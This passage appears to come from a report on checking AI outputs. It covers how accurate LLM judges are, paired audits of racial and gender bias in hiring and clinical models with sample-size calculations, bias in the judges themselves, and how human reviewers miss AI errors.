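Jain and colleagues' judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but usually rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been more than 92% accurate.

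The task partly explains this. To find a fault in the feedback, a judge had to work out what the student intended, what the program did and whether the suggested fix would work. Feedback can sound sensible even when it is wrong about these things, and the prompt contained no reference answer for comparison.

The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting any item that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 31%. A panel does not help much when most of its members miss the same errors.

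About 10% of the verdicts were also missing or in the wrong format. An organisation has to decide how its software treats these cases, because counting a missing verdict as approval would let unchecked text through.

A model that checks text for false claims can seem more accurate than it is when its verdicts are scored against another model's labels. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few examples and scored its verdicts on TRIVIA+ against two sets of labels. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels from a commercial language model but 0.69 against human labels. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes, which then counted as correct.

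### How to put the question to a judge

Narrow questions seem to work better than broad ones. When Hussain and colleagues tested scores individually, a model's rating of whether the reply contained invented entities gave an F1 of 0.58, while its overall hallucination rating gave 0.48. A model can look for a suspicious drug name more easily than it can apply a general idea of hallucination in therapy.

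Rewording a broad question often just makes the judge stricter or more lenient. When Chen and colleagues used a tool to improve their prompt, the catch rate on one collection of natural errors rose from 86% to 96%, but precision fell from 48% to 37%. Lin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on single sentences. Given worked examples, the judge caught 74% of errors at 74% precision. When asked to contrast possibilities, it caught 84% at 57% precision.

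The prompt also has to specify how to handle claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose an answer cites a clinical trial that does not exist. No guideline passage will contradict it, so a verifier that flags only contradictions, as in the cardiology study, will let it pass. A verifier that flags every unsupported claim will catch it, but will also flag true statements that are missing from the source. The stricter rule suits a summary that should contain nothing beyond its source, but a general medical assistant would need a wider collection of sources for the rule to work.

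## Testing for bias across many outputs

Automated review of single texts can catch a wrong dose, but unequal treatment usually shows only when someone compares many outputs.

### Why a single decision can look fair

The argument for comparing outputs has three premises:

1. Unequal treatment is a comparison. A model treats a Black applicant unequally if it would have made a different decision about a White applicant with the same record.
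2. A reviewer of one output sees only half of that comparison, because nobody has asked the model about the other applicant.
3. When a decision is close, the file contains reasonable grounds for either answer, and the model can write a convincing explanation for whichever one it gives.

If all three hold, only a comparison across outputs can separate a biased rejection from a fair one.

Only the third premise needs evidence. The loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues collected provide it, because they include opposite readings of the same debts.

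Bias can be visible in a single output when it is in the wording, as with a slur or a letter that rejects a mother because she will be too busy at home. A fixed rule also makes some errors visible. If an employer interviews everyone with a licence and five years' experience, a reviewer can see that rejecting an applicant who has both was a mistake, but not whether bias caused it.

Even comparing two outputs may not show whether a model is biased. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 24,024 pairs of job applicants, the decision differed within 1,396 pairs, favouring the White candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443. The model clearly favoured White candidates overall, but nearly a third of the differing decisions went the other way.

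### The steps of a paired audit

A paired audit supplies the missing half of the comparison many times over:

1. Choose cases that resemble the model's real work, including plenty of close decisions.
2. Make counterfactual versions of each case.
3. Run every version with the same model, prompt and settings.
4. Compare the rates at which each group gets the better outcome.
5. Compute an interval that shows how much of the gap could be chance.

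For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. When the gap is small, its standard error is roughly:

standard error = √(flipped pairs) ÷ all pairs

This gives 0.16 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, from 1.8 to 2.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Gao and colleagues also calculated the interval by resampling whole job advertisements, because the four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent. The result was the same.

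The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A biased model will seem fair if it does not detect the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group for a sample of their résumés. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A name can also suggest a person's age or income, so an audit needs many names for each group to keep the result from depending on a few unusual ones.

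The measured bias also depends on which output is tested. When prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions of the résumés, but its job recommendations for men leaned only slightly towards management. An employer who uses a model to suggest jobs would learn little from an audit of its salary estimates.

Testing one trait at a time can hide bias that depends on a combination of traits. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. If a model marks Black men down and Black women up by the same amount, a comparison of all Black candidates with all White candidates may show no gap.

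An audit also finds only the biases it tests for. To widen the search, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 inputs for each task and propose traits that might affect the decision. The method found race and gender gaps that were already known, as well as others that earlier manual tests had not covered. One model, QwQ-32B, was 4 percentage points more likely to interview candidates with better Spanish.

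Running more tests produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about one test in twenty will show a significant gap even when the model is fair. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, and the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### How many cases an audit needs

The required number depends mainly on the size of the gap. For two separate groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is:

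cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power. Power is the chance that the audit detects a gap of the stated size, so an audit with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing it.

The formula gives about 270 cases per group for selection rates of 44% and 56%, a gap of 12 points. For rates of 49% and 51%, a gap of 2 points, it gives about 9,800, which is 36 times as many cases for a gap one sixth as large.

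Pairing reduces these numbers because most pairs get the same decision, which removes the variation between one applicant and the next. The approximation becomes:

pairs = 7.85 × flip rate ÷ gap²

| Gap | Separate groups, cases in each | Pairs, if 15% of them flip |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 270 | 80 |
| 6 points | 1,090 | 330 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,900 |

A flip rate of 15% is near the top of the range that Gao and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a flip rate of 5.8%, and at that rate about 1,140 pairs would be enough to detect a 2-point gap. If half of all pairs flipped, pairing would not reduce the sample size needed.

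A program can generate test cases in numbers like these. Keita and colleagues planned almost 1.5 million requests. But an employer with 500 real applicants a year would need decades of records to find a 2-point gap, and a manager could not find it by reading 50 rejection letters.

### A hiring audit with real applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, started with real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 801 applicants had each submitted a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions. A model read each résumé and interview transcript, summarised the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

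The researchers first looked at the scores of the real applicants, using the measure that regulators prefer:

adverse impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the comparison group

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio of 80% or less as a warning sign. Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish similar ratios from an independent audit, but it does not require them to act on a disparity.

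With GPT-3.5, which group did better depended on the cut-off for selection. If only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. At a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and at 3 there was almost no difference. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether a gap came from bias in the model or from differences in the groups' qualifications.

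The paired test avoids this problem. The researchers made eight versions of every application, covering four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict them, such as a reference to a husband. All versions of an application had the same qualifications, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the signals of race and gender.

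Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than White ones. According to the supplemental material, the gaps in hiring rates were a few percentage points and were largest when the employer selected only the top scorers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

*The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded the work, emphasises that the pattern was stable. It persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. But they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, so the results are weaker evidence about the other ten models.

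Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to train bias out of the models overcorrected it. The audit did not test this explanation.

The same study shows a weakness of name-swapping audits. Removing names and pronouns hardly changed the adverse impact ratios, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from what remained. If an employer's software deletes every name before the model reads the file, an audit that swaps only names will find no gap, even if the model responds to an applicant's dialect or previous jobs.

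### Demographic labels in emergency medicine

Omar and colleagues used 500 emergency cases that physicians had validated in the GPT-5 study that also tested the caution line. They presented each case once without a demographic label and once with each of 32 labels, for a total of 16,500 versions. For each version, the model answered four questions: how urgent the case was, whether the patient needed further tests, what level of treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

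If the two labelled versions in a paired design differ, comparing each with the unlabelled version suggests whether the model raised its estimate for one group or lowered it for the other.

GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed to do worse on several measures. It rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases. GPT-4o's rate for comparable groups had been about 41% to 73%.

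Some differences between labels may be reasonable. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. Screening every gay or transgender patient, whatever the complaint, is much harder to justify. But a doctor who saw only one such recommendation might consider it thorough.

Comparing 32 labels with the unlabelled version on four questions gives 128 comparisons, about six of which would be significant by chance alone. The group's earlier study of nine models and more than 1.7 million outputs, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, still found differences after correcting for this. For example, the models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled high-income than for others with the same symptoms.

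*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the test to OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use every day. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, the tool's recommendations on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent, but those on mental-health screening varied sharply by label. This is probably because guidelines largely settle the first three decisions and leave more discretion over screening. If so, auditors should concentrate on the decisions with the fewest rules.

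When each case has a known right answer, an audit can also show which group gets worse decisions. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions by race and sex. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, no difference was significant, although overall accuracy was about the same. Counting significant results is a crude measure because it leaves out gaps that fall just short of significance.

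### Classifiers and judges for biased language

Reviewing texts individually makes more sense for demeaning language. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, can sort each text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A model judge can instead decide whether each text meets a written definition of bias.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) compared three such reviewers in *CoBia*. They provoked 11 models with invented conversations in which the model appeared to have already made a biased claim about a group, then used the reviewers to assess the replies. One reviewer was Granite Guardian, a classifier from IBM. The other two were the same Llama model with different prompts. The first prompt asked whether the reply agreed with a biased opinion, directly or by implication. The second asked only whether the reply logically supported or contradicted the biased claim.

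Four people also judged 300 replies each. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Reviewers compared | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's two prompts | 79% | 0.53 |
| Granite Guardian and the opinion prompt | 67% | 0.16 |
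| Granite Guardian and the logic prompt | 70% | 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian and people | – | 0.10 |
| People with each other | – | 0.54 to 0.55 |

The two reviewers agreed 70% of the time, but a kappa of 0.13 implies that they would have agreed about 66% of the time by chance. Chance agreement was this high because most replies were unbiased, so two reviewers who rarely flagged anything would usually agree.

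Nikeghbal and colleagues' own figure for Granite Guardian contradicts their claim that the automated judges align strongly with people. The agreement between Llama's two prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes under both. People agreed with each other only moderately, so no reviewer could match all of them.

Some of the disagreement arose because the classifier and the opinion prompt flagged replies with offensive language even when the offence was not aimed at the group in question. In a set of such cases where Llama gave different answers to the two prompts, its answer to the logic prompt matched the majority of the human judges 83% of the time. A filter that reacts to rude words may therefore block crude but harmless replies and let through politely worded stereotypes.

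*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) also found that models miss some bias that people recognise. It gave 12 models scenarios based on examples that people had labelled as biased. DeepSeek-R1 called the smallest share unbiased, at 3%, and Llama 3.1 8B the largest, at 33%. The models missed more bias when the question sounded harmless. For example, they were better at noticing an unsupported assumption about who was uncomfortable using a phone than one about who was teaching the other person to use it.

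Every scenario was biased, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a judge that called everything biased would have missed none. This may be why Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, missed only 4% while GPT-4o missed 12%.

### Biases of the judges themselves

An automated reviewer can introduce the unequal treatment it is supposed to prevent. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label short texts in two versions with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English.

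On average, the models were 9 percentage points more likely to call the African American English version toxic, 15 points more likely to call it angry, and 77 points less likely to call it professional. If a company used such a model to screen messages, it would block a larger share of harmless messages from speakers of the dialect than from other people.

The test used only 20 pairs of messages and 15 pairs of personal introductions, so the size of the gaps may differ for other texts. But all 19 models rated the dialect as angrier and less professional, and 18 rated it as more toxic.

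The models rated people with Black names as 3 points more hireable than people with White names, but rated writers of the dialect as 31 points less hireable. An employer who audited only names would conclude that the models slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a judge's labels with a small human-labelled sample, is unlikely to reveal such patterns.

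Judges also react to information about the author. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the framing of answers without changing their facts and measured how seven judges' scores moved. One change attributed an answer to a strong or an outdated model, and another attributed it to a member of a well-regarded or badly regarded social group. The judges gave much lower scores when the cue was negative. The paper's example of a badly regarded author is "an extremist", so the result does not show how the judges treat ordinary ethnic or religious groups.

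Organisations can remove the author's name and affiliation before the judge reads a text. Dialect is harder to remove because it is part of the text, so the judge needs its own paired audit with rewritten versions of the same messages.

### Weighting bias by severity

Mekky and colleagues apply their severity weights to fairness scores from 12 datasets and combine them into a single figure called HALF:

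HALF = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) ÷ sum of weights

Each fairness score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is fairer. Severe uses have a weight of three, and mild uses have a weight of one. Education, translation and recommendations have a weight of two.

The weights changed the results less than the paper suggests. Its "unweighted" figures match the models' scores on one dataset, a test of stereotypes in question answering, rather than their averages across all 12 datasets, so GPT-4.1 seemed to fall from second place when the weights were applied. It ranks fifth of eight both in a plain average of the published scores and in the weighted results.

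| Model | Plain average of the 12 scores | HALF score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| o4-mini | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

Near the top, the weights only swap o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, because o4-mini did better on medical tasks and worse on education and recommendations.

An average score can also hide a serious failure. GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 on recruitment but 0.10 on one of the two mental-health datasets. A clinic should judge the model by the score for its own use, not by the average. One of the two medical datasets tests whether misleading cues in a question distort the model's diagnosis, and does not measure group bias.

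Severity may be more useful for planning an audit. A hospital might decide it must detect a 2-point gap in urgent referrals, while a film website might accept a 12-point gap in its recommendations. With a flip rate of 15%, the hospital would need about 2,900 pairs and the website about 80.

### Invented cases and real decisions

An audit of invented cases shows how a model responds to a signal under test conditions, but the model can respond differently in live use. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found that gaps that had been close to zero returned when an employer's ordinary details were added to the prompt.

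Salinas de León, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, found biases that were consistent across 42 prompt templates and that left Black women with the least favourable outcomes. Putting a relevant number in the prompt counteracted these biases, but adding descriptive details had mixed effects and sometimes made the disparities worse. They recommend auditing models where organisations deploy them, which in practice means using the organisation's own prompt, settings and supporting documents.

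Logs of real decisions record the actual mix of cases and how the whole system behaves, including any change after an update. They may also become evidence in court. In June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Logs do not record how a model would have treated the same applicant if only their gender had been different. Suppose that a model selects 200 of 400 men and 160 of 400 women. The adverse impact ratio is 80%, low enough to cause concern, but the men may have had more relevant experience. Equal selection rates would not prove fairness either, because the women may have been better qualified and should have been selected at a higher rate.

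Logs often lack data on group membership as well. Gaebler and colleagues did not have applicants' self-reported race or gender, so they assigned both by watching the interview videos. A second person repeated the task for 50 applicants and matched the original labels 98% of the time for gender and 90% for race.

An organisation can combine the two approaches by taking real inputs from its logs, changing the group signal and running them through the current system again. To do this, it needs a stored copy of each full input, and someone has to remove details that would contradict the new signal.

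*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* includes a small test of this kind. After experiments with artificial prompts, the researchers changed the demographic labels in anonymised hospital case reports, and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations still shifted significantly. They caution that their results measure bias in a controlled setting and do not predict errors in patient care. A replay tests only the model's recommendation, and in most hospitals and personnel departments a person then decides whether to follow it.

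## People as reviewers

In many organisations, a person reviews a model's recommendation before it takes effect. According to a survey cited in the University of Washington's account of a hiring experiment, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools do not reject applicants without human review. A nurse who approves a drafted reply before a patient sees it has a similar role. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer notices errors and acts on them.

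### The steps of a review

A full review has four steps:

1. Read the draft.
2. Compare it with a source, such as the patient's record.
3. Decide whether to accept it.
4. Correct whatever is wrong.

Checking a model's output is harder than it seems because errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in only about one sentence in 68 of the clinical notes they examined. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of those hallucinations could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or about one sentence in 155. A reviewer who has just read a hundred sound sentences expects the next one to be sound too. The writing gives little warning, because a language model states an invented dose as fluently as a correct one.

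Comparing a draft with a source takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a drafted note. If checking takes nearly as long as writing, the draft saves little time, and a busy reviewer is tempted to skip the comparison. Without a source, reviewers must rely on what they know. Annotators of mental-health replies had to do this, and their average F1 was only 0.54. O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions are even harder to notice.

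The draft can also influence the reviewer's decision. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Anchoring, a related effect, keeps a person's judgement close to the first answer they see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow several explanations from research on people who check how others have coded survey answers. Checkers try to save effort and rely on shortcuts such as first impressions. They may trust a source more than their own reasoning, or assume that a system follows some logic and that an odd answer must have a reason.

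People can also trust an algorithm too little. Some who have seen one fail avoid it afterwards, even where it outperforms people. This aversion raises a reviewer's false-alarm rate, whereas automation bias lowers the catch rate.

The last step adds a practical obstacle. Accepting a draft may take one click, but rejecting it often means writing something better.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts:

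- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, each physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

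Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked the facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct names, doses and test details in drafted notes, but also turn paragraphs into lists and move text to other headings. If a hospital counted every edit as a sign of careful review, it would include some drafts whose errors had been missed.

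Only five physicians noticed the missed ketoacidosis. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, which might have been reasonable for a child who had one. To catch the error, a physician had to reread the original message and make a diagnosis without relying on the draft.

The physicians did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Reviewers may tell an organisation that its review process works even when they miss many errors.

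This was a small study, and the physicians may be more careful with real patients. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, and reviewers might pay less attention in a service with fewer errors, since the researchers note that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. Even if physicians still caught a third of the errors when only 2% of drafts had one, about 133 of the 200 faulty replies in every 10,000 would reach patients, or 1.3% of all replies.

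Reviewers' behaviour varies in live systems. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots used few AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. This suggests more active review than in the simulation, but the editing rates do not show how many errors remained.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 UK general practitioners who used AI to write consultation notes. Forty-one per cent said they corrected nearly all of the notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Yet 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. If the tools make errors at similar rates for everyone, some of the doctors who rarely correct a note are probably approving faulty ones. About half the doctors considered the errors insignificant or minor, so many of the uncorrected errors may do no harm.

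### Figures with the source on the same screen

Beck and colleagues tested a simpler kind of review with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

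Participants judged about two thirds of the values correctly. Their catch rate depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants still had to understand a rule and notice that it applied. The low rate for the last type therefore did not come from a missing source. Another table contained a correct value, but only someone who knew two methods of accounting for purchased electricity could tell that it was correct. Only 21% of participants accepted it.

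Participants did not slow down for errors, either, spending an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one. Review time is therefore a poor indicator of whether someone has noticed a problem.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half of those who had.

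The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from other people in ways the survey did not measure. Telling a trusting reviewer to be sceptical might not have the same effect. It might only lead to more objections, including mistaken ones.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

A reviewer can have all the necessary information and still leave an error partly in place. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist of which of the five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked what mark the work deserved.

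The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average. Every suggested mark was three points out.

| Suggested mark | Source given to the teacher | Average distance from the fair mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | Colleague | 1.38 |
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | AI | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | Colleague | 1.93 |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | AI | 1.81 |

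After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. The label had no significant effect on the distance for lenient marks.

The label appears to have had a smaller effect than the suggested mark itself. Even when the teachers thought a colleague had made the error, they corrected only about half of a harsh one and a little over a third of a lenient one. Hiding that a suggestion came from an AI would therefore probably leave most of the problem. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so the study can't rule out that some of the remaining gap between the teachers' marks and the correct ones may reflect real disagreement about marking.

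Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a harsh AI as competent and responsible. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The teachers rated the marker's qualities only after choosing their own mark, so that choice may have influenced the ratings. Goulas and colleagues also contradict themselves. They link the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh case, but report elsewhere that teachers rated human markers as more able in both cases.

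The AI label affected harsh marks most clearly among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between some groups were uncertain, but together with the results on attitudes in Beck and colleagues' experiment, this pattern is a reason not to assume that the staff most comfortable with AI are the best people to check it.

### Shortlists from a biased recommender

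The teachers could work out a fair mark from the checklist, but a recruiter choosing between two equally qualified candidates has no such standard. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human review would remove racial bias from AI recommendations in this situation.

The researchers recruited 575 people online to screen candidates for 16 occupations, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper, and 528 of them provided usable data. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. Names and membership of student or cultural associations indicated race.

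Participants made their first selection without AI. In later rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that treated the groups equally, favoured one group moderately or recommended only that group. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real models. Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate selected two from one group and one from the other.

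The table gives the estimates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

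When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. When the bias was extreme, they followed the AI about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. The rate was about 85% for low-status jobs.

Following the AI would not have seemed obviously wrong to a participant, because the qualified candidates were equally good and a recommendation of two White men from a group of four is unremarkable on its own. The AI in effect broke a tie, and the bias appeared only when the researchers combined many selections. The experiment does not show that people would follow a biased AI towards a clearly weaker candidate, but bias in hiring models can most easily affect close decisions.

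The researchers removed the 345 of 2,300 rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, so the published figures leave out the least attentive responses. Participants did not make these errors by following the AI, which never recommended that candidate.

A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection. People who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only the other group. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main finding. Sceptics did better with emissions figures, possibly because they could find a wrong number by checking the table, whereas a single shortlist contains nothing comparable to check.

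Most participants were not professional recruiters, and the stakes were hypothetical. But experience of hiring or managing people made no detectable difference, so professional experience alone may not solve the problem.

### Reviews that removed most errors

Human review can work much better than these experiments suggest. O'Kane and colleagues, writing about AI note-taking tools, state that review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that physicians at two US health care organisations dictated in 2016, years before the present generation of language models.

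Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect a patient's care, billing or a legal case.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
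|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of those that remained. Most of the improvement therefore came from specialists whose main task was to correct the text and who normally work with the recording, unlike a physician who approves an AI draft between appointments.

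Speech recognition errors were also often easier to see than a language model's. The software wrote "cereal" for "serial" and had one patient driving an "Academy" when the physician had said "Camry". A language model rarely produces such obvious nonsense. But some of the speech recognition errors read smoothly. In one note, the software left out the instruction to take a strong painkiller only as needed, so the order appeared to call for a dose every four hours. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored the missing words.

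Missing words made up 35% of errors in the software's text and 41% of those in the signed notes. This modest increase fits the idea that reviewers find omissions harder to catch than other errors.

Newer evidence from language models is encouraging but limited. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which six physicians wrote discharge notes with a model's help. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. With a single error and six reviewers, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to nearly 100%.

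The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes without the model, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so the researchers thought most of the missing information was unimportant.

An expert with a clear source and no other task can find subtler errors. In the cardiology study, an internist found such errors among claims that an automated verifier had accepted, which shows that a specialist can add to an automated check. The study had no independent count of the errors the internist missed.

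### Changes to the review task

Many proposed improvements are meant to make reviewers more careful. Beck and colleagues tested whether money would help by offering half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of the basic £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying hard. It also could not have helped anyone who did not understand the accounting rule.

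Early experience of the AI made no meaningful difference either. The first three values were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but both groups then caught errors at similar rates. This is evidence against relying on a few obvious mistakes during training to make staff vigilant, although three tables cannot reproduce the effect of months of using a reliable system.

The work required to object did affect behaviour. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's value. They rejected fewer values and missed more errors than the other half, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The paper's summary emphasises the missed errors, but the extra work seems mainly to have made people more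 reluctant to object.

One likely explanation is that typing a correction forced people to test their doubts. Someone who doubted a correct value had to look for a better one, and might accept the original after failing to find one. Other participants probably accepted a wrong value to avoid looking for the right one. If missed errors could do serious harm, a single "this looks wrong" button is safer than a form that requires the reviewer to supply the correct answer.

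Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the outputs and another correct those flagged as wrong, so that raising an objection creates no extra work for the person who raises it. They did not test this arrangement. It would probably catch a larger share of errors, but also send more mistaken objections to the people making corrections.

The evidence is mixed on whether taking longer improves review. Participants who took longer were more accurate after adjustment for other factors, but they also rejected more correct values. Without the adjustment, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. An organisation should not expect a minimum reading time to improve review by itself, since a reviewer can spend that time on the wrong part of the text.

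Explanations from the AI can help or harm. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance, but note that the benefit depends on the type of explanation and the task. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Explanations are also model output, so reviewers may need to check them too.

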